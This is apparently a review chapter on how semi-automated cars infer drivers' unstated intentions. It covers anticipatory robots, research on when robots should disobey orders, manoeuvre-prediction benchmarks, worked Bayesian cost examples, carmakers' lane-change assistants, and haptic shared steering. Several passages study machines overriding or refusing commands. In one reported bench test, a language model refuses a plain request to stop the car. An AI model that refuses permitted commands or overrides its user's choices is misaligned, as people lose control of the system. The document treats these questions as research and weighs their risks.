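Huang and Mutlu did not measure trust, but their participants rated the anticipatory robot as more aware of what they wanted than the reactive one (5.09 against 3.91). Eight said they preferred the anticipatory robot for being quick and proactive. Two preferred the reactive robot. One of these two found it "freaky" that the anticipatory robot seemed to follow their gaze, and the other had seen it set off in the wrong direction.

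Anticipation therefore makes working with a robot feel smoother and often faster. The evidence that it raises trust is much weaker. Hoffman and Breazeal's experiments are close to the test proposed earlier, in which two machines are equally reliable and only one acts on what the person has left unsaid. Trust did not differ significantly in either experiment, as would be expected if reliability alone explained trust. Hoffman and Breazeal suggest that people expect little of robots, so even a reactive lamp that generally worked got good ratings.

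But these results don't rule out an effect. With only 33 people, the figures for the lamp are compatible with anything from a slight fall in trust to a rise of more than a point. Reliability was also imperfectly matched, because an anticipatory robot sometimes starts the wrong action and has to correct itself.

The comments favour anticipation more than the trust scores do. Nobody had told the factory workers that a robot might anticipate, yet many of those with the reactive one complained that it didn't. One had "expected more predictive behavior from the robot", and others called it a tool rather than a team member. This supports the second premise, that people expect a partner to fill in what they leave unsaid, at least when the job is repetitive and the next step is obvious. A commuter might feel the same about a car that has to be told every morning to move over for the same exit.

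Anticipation also had side effects. When some of the factory workers noticed that the robot was changing its behaviour, they varied their own to find out how it worked, which gave it less consistent behaviour to learn from. Several people who worked with the anticipatory lamp criticised themselves and worried about slowing it down. One wrote, "I am obsolete." No one made such comments about the reactive lamp. If drivers reacted this way, they might hesitate to overrule a car that seemed quicker than they were. That would be a serious problem with partial automation (Level 2), where drivers have to supervise the car.

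The smoothie robot moved towards the fruit early but picked nothing up until the customer asked for it, a safeguard that suits driving well. It guessed correctly only 56% of the time, yet it was faster on average even when it was wrong, partly because many of its wrong guesses were right next to the correct fruit. A car that predicts a lane change could similarly match its speed to a gap in the next lane but wait for the driver to indicate before moving over. The comparison has limits, because a robot arm that sets off in the wrong direction surprises only the customer, while a car that slows down for no visible reason also surprises whoever is behind it.

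### The case for doing as one is told

If anticipation makes teamwork smoother but has not clearly increased trust, a designer might reasonably prefer a car that follows commands literally. Such a car is easier to predict because the same input always has the same result. One of the factory workers praised the reactive robot because it "never let the human down with its predictability". Klein and colleagues warned that adaptive machines can be harder to predict.

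A car that follows commands literally is also easier to test. A tester can list the commands, write down what should happen after each one and check whether it does. When a car infers what the driver wants, the right response depends on the driver's intention, which the tester can't observe and the driver may not remember.

The last argument concerns authority. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the manoeuvre, and it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a lane change the car made by guessing what they wanted. Regulation No. 171 lets systems be partly literal, since they need not check whether a manoeuvre the driver starts is legal.

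The first and third arguments, about predictability and authority, are weaker than they look. A literal car is predictable only to a driver who knows what its commands mean. Most of the Tesla and General Motors owners in Mueller and colleagues' survey were wrong about what would happen when they turned the wheel, and many people with Zhang and colleagues' literal robot mistook its literalness for poor hearing. When a command leaves something out, someone else decides it. If the driver sets a speed and the designers have chosen how hard the car brakes behind a lorry, the driver did not make that choice either. The argument about checking is stronger, since a designer's default is at least the same for everyone and can be written down.

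### When obedience costs the driver something

A driver's orders can also be mistaken. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) write that a self-driving car should certainly give way if its owner tries to take over because it is going too fast in snow, but that it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

They analyse the problem with a simple model. In each round, a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to comply. The value of an action to the person is a weighted sum of its features:

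value = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

For an overtaking manoeuvre, the features might be the time it saves and the space it leaves beside the lorry. The person knows the weights, but the robot doesn't. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake. The chance of ordering a particular action is proportional to exp(value / β), so the person always orders the best action when β is close to zero and orders at random when β is very large.

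The robot estimates the weights from all the orders it has received and then picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may not be the one the person has just ordered. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model and the best possible estimate never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys, and that it does better if the person ever makes mistakes. This is because obeying is always one of its options, and it chooses another only when the evidence favours it. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, since a robot that always complies can't do better than the orders it gets.

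A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows both the benefit and the danger. A driver always wants a long gap to the car ahead and sets it with a button each morning, but presses "short" by mistake one time in five. The car can't detect this preference directly, so it uses whichever setting the driver has chosen more often, or the latest one if there is a tie.

On the third morning, the car overrides the driver if the first two choices agreed and the third differs. This happens 16% of the time, and in four out of five of these cases the driver has pressed the wrong button. The car provides the gap the driver wants 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a car that follows commands literally.

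Now suppose the driver never presses the wrong button. On one morning in five, heavy traffic makes a short gap the better choice, because other cars would cut into a long one. The car's model has no feature for traffic.

| Why the driver chooses a short gap one time in five | Literal car is right | Inferring car is right |
|---|---|---|
| By mistake | 80% | 89.6% |
| For a reason missing from the car's model | 100% | 84% |

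Every override in the second row is a mistake, but the button presses look the same in both rows, so the car can't use them to determine which row applies.

Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. Robots whose models lacked some of the features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, but they still eventually learned to improve on the person's orders. A designer who is unsure whether drivers care about something should therefore include it in the model.

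They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. Suppose one route is both the quickest and the smoothest, another is the slowest and roughest, and a third is halfway between them. No weighting of speed and comfort makes the middle route the best choice. If the driver orders it anyway, the driver has either made a mistake or cares about something else, such as passing a petrol station. In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how many made sense individually. If too many did not, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were missing. The check would not detect the problem with the gap setting, because either choice makes sense for some driver.

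The model measures how well the robot serves the person but leaves out trust, and a car that serves the driver better could still be trusted less. In the first row of the table, over 1,000 third mornings, the inferring car would correct 128 slips and override 32 correct choices. A driver with a literal car would probably blame themselves for the slips, but with the inferring car they would blame the car for the 32 overrides and might not notice many of the corrections. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but they advise designers to err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

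### Refusing an order

A machine sometimes has good reason to refuse a command outright. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, call a refusal "constructive disobedience" when it serves a higher rule or the person's underlying goal. They focus mainly on cases where the machine has information the person lacks, and the person would not have given the order if they had known it.

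Staff at two US Navy research centres read about two warehouse robots, and the analysis covered 55 people's answers. A remote worker tells each robot to put a pallet in a spot that turns out to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot replies "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other refuses, explaining that this would break safety regulations.

People rated the robot that refused higher than the obedient robot on every trust scale. Its trustworthiness averaged 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.84 for the obedient robot, and people's willingness to rely on it averaged 4.38 out of 7, compared with 2.86. The gap was widest on questions about difficult tasks, such as whether people would want the robot with them for a very hard task. They rated the robot that refused as slightly less predictable, but that difference is small enough to be chance. They wanted a way to monitor both robots'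 decisions about equally, so the refusal did not make them feel they could stop checking.

This is better evidence that inferring what people want increases trust than the experiments with anticipatory robots. However, participants only read a story about an order someone else had given. They were told that the spot was in front of an emergency exit, so they knew the refusal was right. The robot also explained its refusal in a sentence. People rated it much higher for providing appropriate information, so some of the extra trust may have come from the explanation rather than the disobedience.

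Like the warehouse robot, a car that refuses to change lanes because a motorcycle is in the driver's blind spot is acting on information the driver lacks, and the driver would agree if they had it. But when the robot refuses, the pallet stays where it is, whereas the car keeps moving. If the driver wanted to avoid something in the road, staying in the lane may be more dangerous than changing lanes.

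The refusal could also be wrong. If the sensors mistake a guardrail for a motorcycle, the system firmly refuses the command and gives the driver a false reason. Briggs and Wasylyshyn did not test mistaken refusals, but they suspect that enough of them could make people trust such a machine less than one that always obeys.

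## How a car infers an unstated intention and when it should act

A car that does more than follow literal commands has to estimate what the driver wants and then decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on. These are separate problems, because a car that infers the driver's intention correctly nine times out of ten can still be unpleasant to drive if, the tenth time, it makes a lane change the driver didn't want.

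### Destination, manoeuvre and control input

A car may try to infer where the driver is going, which manoeuvre comes next, or how the driver is about to move the wheel and pedals.

The driver has often entered the destination already. If not, the car can guess it from the driver's habits, such as making the same trip at the same time every weekday. It has minutes to collect evidence, and a wrong guess usually leads to a detour at worst. But drivers also change their plans on the way. In *Find My Friend*, Zhang, You and colleagues give the example of someone who spots a friend by the road and wants to offer them a lift. In a taxi, a passenger could tell the driver to pull over, but a navigation system may not have that stop as a destination, or the stop may be too close to leave time for entering it.

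A car can infer the driver's next manoeuvre, such as a lane change, turn or stop, from the driver's eyes, head and indicator, and from the car's speed, its position in the lane, the traffic and the map. Some signs appear earlier than others. In *A Driver's Physiology Sensor-Based Driving Risk Prediction Method for Lane-Changing Process*, drivers' heart rhythms changed first, while they were still taking in the situation. Their eye movements became active as they formed the intention, and their use of the controls revealed the manoeuvre only once they were carrying it out. Software that relies only on the car's motion therefore detects the intention late. *Mind2Drive* (2026), a study of drivers' brain signals on real roads, makes the same criticism of methods based on vehicle motion.

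The best evidence of what a driver will do next with the controls is what they are doing with them now. *A framework for testing independence* describes Dario Salvucci's method, which simulates the steering and accelerator use that each possible intention would produce and picks the intention that best matches what the driver is doing. If the steering fits a lane change better than staying in lane, the software infers a lane change. The simulation can also estimate how the driver will steer next, which is useful when the system is steering too.

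Drivers do not always make the manoeuvres they intend. *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which people drove on a test road in their own style. The researchers also counted "failed" lane changes, which drivers had intended but did not carry out. They had to infer these intentions from eye and head movements, indicators and the surrounding traffic, which are much the same signs as a car would use.

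Most datasets used to test prediction software record only what drivers did. Suppose a driver wants to overtake but sees a fast car in the mirror and stays in lane. The dataset records the driver going straight on, so the test counts a correct detection of the wish to overtake as a false alarm.

### How early software can predict a manoeuvre

For *Brain4Cars*, which still serves as a benchmark, Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2016) fitted ten people's own cars with cameras, GPS and a speed logger and recorded 1,180 miles of ordinary driving. They marked 274 lane changes, 131 turns and 295 stretches of driving straight. One camera followed the driver's head, another filmed the road, and a map showed upcoming junctions and exits. Every 0.8 seconds, the software used the previous five seconds of data to estimate the probability of a turn or lane change in each direction, and it made a prediction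 when one of these probabilities passed a set threshold.

The team's 2015 model predicted 71.2% of actual manoeuvres (its recall), and 77.4% of its predictions were correct (its precision). The following year, a neural network with better head tracking raised recall to 87.4% and precision to 90.5%. Its correct predictions came on average about 3.2 seconds before the manoeuvre.

The software worked best with data on both the driver and the road. In one of the simpler models that Jain and colleagues tested, recall was 37% with data from the driver's face alone, 60% with data from outside the cabin alone, and 68% with both.

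Later methods have scored higher on the same recordings. *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists several above 90%, including one with an accuracy of 94.1%. But these recordings cover only ten drivers, and the prediction times are easy to misread because researchers conventionally count back from the moment the car crosses the lane line, as *Looking Inside Out* (2023) notes. By then the car has already been moving sideways for a while, so a prediction made three seconds before the crossing comes less than three seconds before the driver starts to steer.

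Newer tests are harder. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) used 1,568 video clips covering seven manoeuvres, including U-turns and slowing down. Its models predicted the right manoeuvre about 74% of the time, or 68% without information about where the driver was looking.

Lane changes may be especially hard to predict from the driver's body. In *DriveMotion*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave software eight seconds of a driver's posture and movement, recorded during everyday driving, and had it predict whether a manoeuvre would begin in the next two seconds. Its predictions were better than chance for turns and hard braking, but not clearly better for lane changes. The software had no view of the road and no gaze tracking, and the 10,000 test samples contained only about 40 lane changes to each side, too few to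 reveal a weak signal.

A lane change to a given side began in only 0.4% of the two-second windows, whereas more than half of the events in Brain4Cars were manoeuvres. Precision measured on a dataset with so many manoeuvres is a poor guide to how often a car would be wrong on an ordinary drive. Suppose a system detects 87% of manoeuvres and gives a false alarm in 10% of the stretches where the driver goes straight. The 10% is invented but roughly fits the Brain4Cars results. With the Brain4Cars mix of events, about 92% of the system's manoeuvre predictions would be right. If only 50 of every 1,000 stretches contained a manoeuvre, it would make about 44 correct predictions and 95 false ones, so fewer than a third would be right.

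### From a glance to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should change an estimate. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the cue is if the driver wants to change lanes than if they don't. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

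All the numbers in this example are invented. A driver is behind a slow lorry on a motorway. The chance that they want to change lanes is 0.2, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The driver then glances at the mirror, checks over their shoulder and indicates.

| Latest cue | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of a wanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry ahead | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mirror glance | 8 | 2 | 0.67 |
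| Shoulder check | 10 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Indicator | 20 | 400 | 0.998 |

The second row may be easier to follow as counts of drivers. Of 100 drivers behind such a lorry, 20 want to change lanes and 80 do not. If 16 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 glance at the mirror, then 16 of the 24 drivers who glance, or two thirds, want to change lanes.

The table wrongly treats the cues as independent. Someone who sees a sports car in the mirror may well turn their head to watch it pass. If, among drivers who glance in the mirror, half of those who want to change lanes and a quarter of those who don't also look over their shoulder, the shoulder check has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and raises the probability to 0.80 instead of 0.95. This is a realistic worry, since Jain and colleagues found that their false alarms came mainly from distracted drivers talking to passengers or looking at the scenery.

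The starting probability matters just as much. If it were 0.4%, as in the everyday driving that Wang and colleagues analysed, the same mirror glance and shoulder check would raise it only to 24%. A slow lorry ahead can therefore be stronger evidence than either look. Adding the indicator would raise the probability to 87%, which seems too low, since few people indicate without meaning to move. The indicator's true likelihood ratio is probably well above 20.

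### Waiting, asking or acting

A probability doesn't tell the car what to do. That also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that an unwanted lane change costs 10, failing to make a wanted one costs 1, and asking the driver costs 0.3, because every question is a small interruption. If *p* is the probability that the driver wants to change lanes, the expected costs are:

- waiting: p × 1
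- asking: 0.3
- acting: (1 − p) × 10

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.3. Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when 10 × (1 − *p*) is below 0.3, which means *p* is above 0.97. Between 0.3 and 0.97, the car should ask.

| Latest cue | Cost of waiting | Cost of asking | Cost of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry ahead | 0.20 | 0.30 | 8.00 | Wait |
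| Mirror glance | 0.67 | 0.30 | 3.33 | Ask |
| Shoulder check | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.48 | Ask |
| Indicator | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.02 | Act |

The mirror glance and the shoulder check are silent cues, which drivers give without meaning to tell the car anything. With the possible outcomes weighted this way, even both cues together only justify asking the driver, though a car that interprets them well can ask at the right moment. It should still wait to change lanes until the driver indicates, which is already close to a command.

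If the car couldn't ask, acting would be better than waiting above a probability of 0.91, so the car would change lanes after the shoulder check. A larger penalty for asking also lowers the threshold for acting. If the driver is in the middle of a conversation and an interruption carries a penalty of 0.6, the car should wait until the probability reaches 0.6, and the threshold for acting drops to 0.94. The shoulder check would again be enough for the car to act, provided the cues were independent.

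These calculations assume that the driver answers correctly and in time. They also cover only what the driver wants, so the car still has to check that the next lane is clear, however certain the inference is.

Zhang and colleagues studied changes of destination in an experiment where the driver gave an automated car a photo of a friend and asked it to look for them on the way. When the car spotted the friend first, it either asked for approval to drive over or went without asking. The researchers also varied how much the display explained. More independent versions of the car reduced drivers' workload, and fuller explanations raised trust and satisfaction. The most independent version with the fullest explanation did best.

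This result seems to favour acting. It differs from earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite, in which people preferred moderately proactive machines and disliked very proactive ones. But the driver had already asked the car to find the friend, so the car had little left to infer, and the participants used interface prototypes, not a car on the road. The result suggests that people accept independent action towards a goal they have set. It doesn't show how they would feel if the car had guessed the goal as well.

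### What carmakers do with a glance

BMW Group's *Symbiotic Drive* describes a motorway assistant that suggests a lane change and makes it only after the driver confirms by looking in the wing mirror. In the worked example, by contrast, the glance came first and prompted the car to ask a question.

That makes the glance better evidence, because the driver knows what it will mean. But a driver who hasn't decided yet also has good reason to check the mirror for room. If drivers welcome half of the car's suggestions, always look when they agree and look half the time when they don't, a glance raises the probability of agreement only from 0.5 to 0.67. The car needs a way to tell the two kinds of look apart, perhaps by their length. One advantage of the design over a button is that the driver has at least looked towards the lane the car is about to enter.

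BMW also uses signs of intention to decide when its safety functions should not act. BMW Group's *With the launch of the Neue Klasse* (2026) describes a lane keeping assistant that warns or steers only if the car leaves its lane unintentionally or is about to collide. The company counts use of the indicator, an active steering input or a shoulder check as a sign that the driver means to leave the lane. The assistant then does not intervene unless it predicts that the car will collide or leave the road.

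The consequences of a wrong guess are different here. A car that mistakes a deliberate move for a drift annoys the driver by tugging at the wheel, while the opposite error leaves a drifting driver without a warning. A parent who turns round to a child in the back seat may look much like a driver checking over their shoulder, and is also more likely than most drivers to drift. BMW's exception for collisions limits the harm, so a wrong guess matters most when the car drifts into a lane that looks empty.

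BMW's published figures don't establish how well this works. BMW Group's *When do active safety intervene* (2026) reports that 1.3 million of its cars in Europe drove 1.6 billion kilometres in July 2026. They warned drivers of possible collisions about 8 million times and, according to the company, helped to prevent one by steering or braking in 243,977 cases. That is about one warning every 200 kilometres and one intervention every 6,600. But these cars had the previous generation of assistance, and the company does not say how many warnings and interventions were unnecessary.

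Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, now encourages designs of this kind. In *Overbearing safety tech is annoying, but BMW and Polestar have nailed it*, Barker describes the Driver State Link, part of Euro NCAP's 2026 tests. The car can hold back an intervention if it can tell that the driver is alert and looking ahead, but it steps in earlier if the driver seems distracted or tired.

The link estimates the driver's attention, not the next manoeuvre, but attention is useful evidence of intention. A driver who crosses a lane line while watching the road is more likely to be doing so on purpose. An attentive driver can also correct a mistake without help, so a late warning is less dangerous.

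In the Volvo test-track experiments, however, some drivers watched the road and still hit the obstacle. A system that delays its help because the driver is looking ahead would give such a driver less time.

### Lane changes begun by the car

Mercedes-Benz's new Proactive Lane Change Assist can change lanes on the motorway without a command or confirmation for each change, according to Adnkronos' *Mercedes-Benz MB.DRIVE*. Gazzetta.gr's *Mercedes-Benz* lists two uses, passing a slower vehicle and reaching the right lane for an exit. The older Lane Change Assist starts a lane change when the driver taps the indicator, according to a Mercedes-Benz factsheet. Both functions are partial automation (Level 2). Rhein-Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Autobauer* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new functions make long drives more relaxing.

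Before an exit, the route shows that the driver has to change lanes, so only the timing is uncertain. Behind a slow lorry, the car relies on the assumption that people want to get past, but a driver who is early for an appointment or saving battery charge may be content to stay behind it.

In the worked example, the probability that the driver behind the lorry wanted to change lanes was 0.2. Changing lanes immediately would be the best choice at that point only if an unwanted lane change were less than a quarter as bad as a missed one. That is hard to believe when the driver is responsible for the manoeuvre and may have to check the next lane in a hurry. The design makes more sense if the probability is much higher from the start. Drivers who choose to switch on automatic lane changes have in effect said in advance that they want them, and for many of these drivers that may well be true nearly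 every time.

With BMW's design, the driver therefore answers a question at each lane change, while with Mercedes-Benz's the driver has to notice and stop unwanted changes. Mercedes-Benz's design is less work for the driver if the car is almost always right, but it depends on the driver paying attention when the car is wrong.

### Telling the car in words

Drivers can also say what they want, though often indirectly. *LLM4AD* (2024) describes tests of a system called Talk2Drive on a real car. Drivers expressed their preferences or feelings with varying directness, and GPT-4, a large language model, interpreted them. It then wrote short programs that changed settings, such as the target speed or how far ahead the car looked when following its path. Conventional driving software handled the rest of the driving, including the steering.

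In every driving scenario, people took over from the car less often with Talk2Drive than without it, with reductions of 56.3% to 100%. A memory of each driver's earlier requests cut takeovers by up to 65.2% compared with the system without memory.

These results are encouraging, but takeovers only indirectly measure how well the car understood its drivers. A driver who thinks the car is going too fast can ask it to slow down instead of braking. Some of the improvement may therefore come from drivers being able to speak to the car at all, even if it understood only the plainest requests. Some trials, held in a parking lot, were also easier than driving in ordinary traffic because the car followed a fixed path and the driver's words affected only its speed.

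The division of labour in Talk2Drive works well when the model is unsure what the driver wants. If the model wrongly concludes that a driver is in a hurry, the car goes a little faster than the driver would like, and the driver can correct it with another sentence, whereas a wrong lane change is over before the driver can finish objecting.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards by running Talk2Drive's published code on a computer, without driving a car. In this version, the language model chose among ready-made actions, such as stopping and changing lanes. For each of four models, someone spoke 30 commands into a laptop, speech recognition software transcribed them, and the model picked an action. The researchers wanted to show which errors could happen, not how often they do, and newer models have since replaced all four.

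| Spoken request | What the system chose |
|---|---|
| "Stop here please" | Three models stopped; GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help |
| "Please speed up" | All four models changed to the left lane |
| "The front vehicle is weird" | Three models changed to the right lane; one adjusted the speed |
| "Slow down and move to the right lane" | Two models changed to the right lane, one only adjusted the speed, and one changed to the left lane |

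The requests to stop and to speed up show two different kinds of mistake. A literal system would have obeyed the plain command "Stop here please". The response to "Please speed up" is harder to judge. Behind a slow lorry, moving left may be the only way to go faster, so the lane change could be a good guess at what the driver wants. On an empty road it would make no sense. Given the penalties in the worked example, a car in any doubt should ask the driver.

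The lane change to the wrong side is the most worrying because the speech recognition had failed and passed on an empty message, yet the model still chose a manoeuvre. In another run, the speech recognition turned a request about parking into a Welsh sentence, and the model still picked an action, which happened to be the right one. Under Bayes' rule, an empty message is no evidence that the driver wants to change lanes, so the estimate of that intention should not change. The system had no step for checking whether it had enough information to act.

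The models were also slow. The fastest, which was also the one that refused to stop, took an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to action, and two others took 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels between 56 and 113 metres in that time. The fourth model, which reasons at length before it answers, once took 105 seconds, during which a car at the same speed would travel more than three kilometres. Current models may be quicker or more accurate, but even a two-second delay makes speech better suited to preferences than to anything urgent.

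### When the car guesses wrong

The bench test didn't involve anyone driving a moving car, so it can't show how people react to such errors. There is less evidence on this than on prediction, and some of it is anecdotal. Barker, who edits a car magazine, writes that assistance systems often seem to work against the driver, and used to switch off lane keeping before every drive. In BMW's iX3 and the Polestar 3, Barker left it on for the first time in years. In another car, the warnings were so persistent that Barker covered the driver-monitoring camera.

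This is one person's experience, and car journalists change cars more often than most people, but it shows two ways wrong guesses can do more than annoy. A driver who switches the system off loses its help when it would have been right. A driver who covers the camera removes the best source of information about what they intend, so the car has to infer it from its own movements and the road.

At Level 2, a driver can always override the car but may still not feel in control. If they have to cancel a lane change they never asked for, they may feel that the car is making the decisions. Asking the driver to confirm first partly avoids this, because the driver decides before the car starts to change lanes. But if the car asks after every mirror glance, the driver may feel nagged.

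Guo and Yang's model gives a rough idea of how trust might recover, although they fitted it to people working with simulated drones. With the earlier invented weights, in which a failure counts five times as much as a success, a car that changes lanes after the shoulder check, when it is right about 95% of the time, would hold a driver's trust at 0.79. If it waited for the indicator, it would be right 99.8% of the time and hold trust at 0.99.

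In the earlier example with these weights, a driver needed thirty successes to make up for one failure. At five lane changes a day, that takes six days. Ayoub and colleagues' video experiment suggested that behaviour may take longer to recover than opinion, so if a car guesses badly in its first week, the driver could keep cancelling its lane changes for some time.

The recovery also depends on the driver leaving the function on. Someone who switches off automatic lane changes after one bad experience will not see the thirty good ones. This is a practical reason for the car to move between asking and acting as it learns about its driver. When a driver cancels a lane change, the car could go back to asking for a while instead of carrying on as before or stopping lane changes entirely. Each yes would then give the driver some evidence that the car guesses well, and if a guess was wrong, the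 driver would only have to say no.

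## Steering and braking together

When a car starts a lane change the driver doesn't want, the driver can cancel it. Often, though, the driver agrees with the manoeuvre and only wants the car half a metre further out or a little slower. Shared control lets them make that adjustment while the system keeps working. Haptic shared control is the kind drivers feel as force on the wheel or pedals.

### A spring in the steering

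Griffiths and Gillespie's *Shared Control Between Human and Machine* describes an early version from the University of Michigan, a motorized steering control that a person and an automatic controller could turn at the same time. The person could feel which way the controller was steering and either follow or override it.

A basic system of this kind runs through the same four steps many times a second:

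1. The software picks a path and works out the wheel angle that would keep the car on it.
2. It compares this target angle with the wheel's actual angle.
3. A motor pushes the wheel towards the target with a torque, or turning force, that grows with the gap.
4. The driver's torque adds to the motor's, and the total turns the wheel.

The third step follows the formula for a spring:

system torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle)

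Take an invented stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres per degree. If the driver wants a line that needs the wheel 10 degrees away from the system's target, the motor pulls back with 0.1 × 10 = 1 newton-metre. The driver has to hold 1 newton-metre the other way for as long as the two angles differ. On a wheel of ordinary size, that is about 5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. (The example ignores the tyres, which also tend to straighten the wheel.)

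Drivers rarely hold the wheel at an exact angle. Their arms give a little under load, like a second spring, and the wheel settles where the two torques cancel. The next table uses the same invented system, with its target at 0 degrees and a driver aiming for 10.

| Stiffness of the driver's arms (newton-metres per degree) | Wheel settles at | Driver's torque (newton-metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hands off) | 0° | 0 |
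| 0.1 | 5° | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.5° | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 9° | 0.9 |

A driver can therefore take over more of the steering by tensing their arms, and give it back by relaxing them. The driver needs no switch or button to do this, and can make the change as gradually as they like.

The designer's main difficulty is choosing the system's stiffness. At 0.02 newton-metres per degree, a 10-degree disagreement produces only 0.2 newton-metres, which a driver with a loose grip could miss. At 0.5 newton-metres per degree, it produces 5 newton-metres, and a driver who has to dodge something will have to steer hard against the system.

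The driver may also read too much into the force, which shows only where the system is steering now, not what it has detected or what it will do in three seconds. If the system misses a parked lorry and holds its lane, the target and actual angles agree, and the wheel feels as it would on an empty road.

Shared control can also do without the force. In what Wang and colleagues call indirect shared control, software mixes the two inputs after the driver has turned the wheel:

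steering = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × system's input

Here λ (lambda) is the driver's share, from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.7 and the system's input is 0, then when the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees, the car steers as though they had turned it 7 degrees. The driver doesn't have to push against a motor. But the position of the steering wheel no longer shows where the front wheels point, and a driver who gets less steering than they asked for may not know why.

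### Letting go at a threshold

Under traded control, the system stops steering once the driver's torque passes a set limit. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) set that limit at 0.2 newton-metres, above which the system's torque fell to zero. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the limit for more than a second, the system gradually resumed steering.

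With the invented stiffness of 0.1, a driver would reach this limit with the wheel only 2 degrees from the system's target. Beyond that point they would no longer have to push against the motor, which helps if they want to hold a different line for a while. But the resistance disappears suddenly, so a driver who was pushing hard may overshoot. And if they relax too soon, the system resumes steering toward the path they were trying to avoid.

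Under both traded and shared control, the driver and the system can push against each other. Researchers call this torque conflict. George and colleagues measured it by multiplying the two torques, which gives a negative number when they point in opposite directions, and ignoring anything below a small threshold. The conflict should be brief under traded control, but under shared control it lasts as long as the disagreement.

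### Four design choices

A system can reduce torque conflict by aiming for a line that the driver would have chosen anyway. *Four design choices for haptic shared control* (van Paassen, Boink and colleagues, 2017) separates the design into four decisions and puts the choice of line first.

| Design choice | What the designer decides |
|---|---|
| Reference path | Which line the system steers for, ideally one that a person would take |
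| Strength of feedback | How hard the wheel pushes once the car has strayed from that line |
| Level of support | How much of the steering for a bend the motor supplies, even if the car is exactly on the line |
| Level of authority | How stiffly the wheel holds to the system's angle, and so how hard it is to overrule |

The stiffness in the invented example is a matter of the level of authority. The level of support is the least obvious of the four choices. A system that only corrects errors does nothing in a bend until the car has drifted, so the driver turns the wheel alone and then feels a push for turning it differently than the system would have. A system with support helps turn the wheel from the start of the bend.

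*A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) reports the first test of the design. Sixteen people, aged 23 to 28, drove through bends in a simulator at a fixed 86 km/h. The researchers recorded them steering without help, fitted a mathematical driver model to their average line, and used the result as the reference path. They then compared the new controller with an older one that steered for the centre of the road 0.7 seconds ahead. Neither controller stiffened the wheel around a chosen angle, so the experiment did not test the level of authority.

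With the new controller, driver and system opposed each other 2.3 times less often. Drivers also needed 3.2 times less torque than with the older controller and 2.8 times less than when steering unaided. In right-hand bends, the older controller had made drivers push harder than they did without assistance.

Yet drivers did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than the older one, or than driving without help. In the experiments with anticipatory robots, teamwork also became smoother without a clear gain in trust. Sixteen people may be too few to show a modest difference in ratings. Drivers also may not much mind a little resistance on an easy road with repeated bends.

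The reduction in conflict probably overstates the design's benefit, because the reference path came from the same drivers on the same kind of road. On an unfamiliar road, the car would have to predict how its driver takes each bend. The two controllers also differed in both path and structure, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of each. Researchers in Delft are still working on the ratings problem, most recently Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026) in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*.

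### Silent failures beside a motorcyclist

George and colleagues compared shared and traded steering when the system made a dangerous mistake without warning. Their 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36 and recruited from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, wore virtual reality headsets and steered with a motorised wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h, and drivers could not use the pedals. On a winding two-way road, they repeatedly had to pull into the opposite lane to pass slower vehicles while facing oncoming traffic.

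After some practice, each person did one drive by hand, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Each drive lasted less than two minutes. In every automated drive, the system at some point steered towards the side of a motorcyclist, as though it had not detected the rider, and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system was still in development and told them to step in when it behaved unsafely.

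The differences between the two kinds of steering appear below in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results normally vary.

| Measure | Traded compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer | < 0.001 |
| Driver's greatest steering torque | 0.57 higher | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
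| Torque conflict | No clear difference | 0.42 |

Drivers with shared control reacted sooner, needed less force and kept a somewhat larger margin. But part of the gap in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. They timed the reaction up to when the driver's torque opposed the system's under shared control, but up to when the driver had taken over under traded control. A driver who is just holding the wheel firmly will oppose any sudden turn by the motor, perhaps before noticing the motorcycle. This resistance is useful because the car swerves less, but it is not quite the same as being more alert. The margin to the motorcycle is a better guide to safety, and shared control's advantage on that measure was smaller and less certain.

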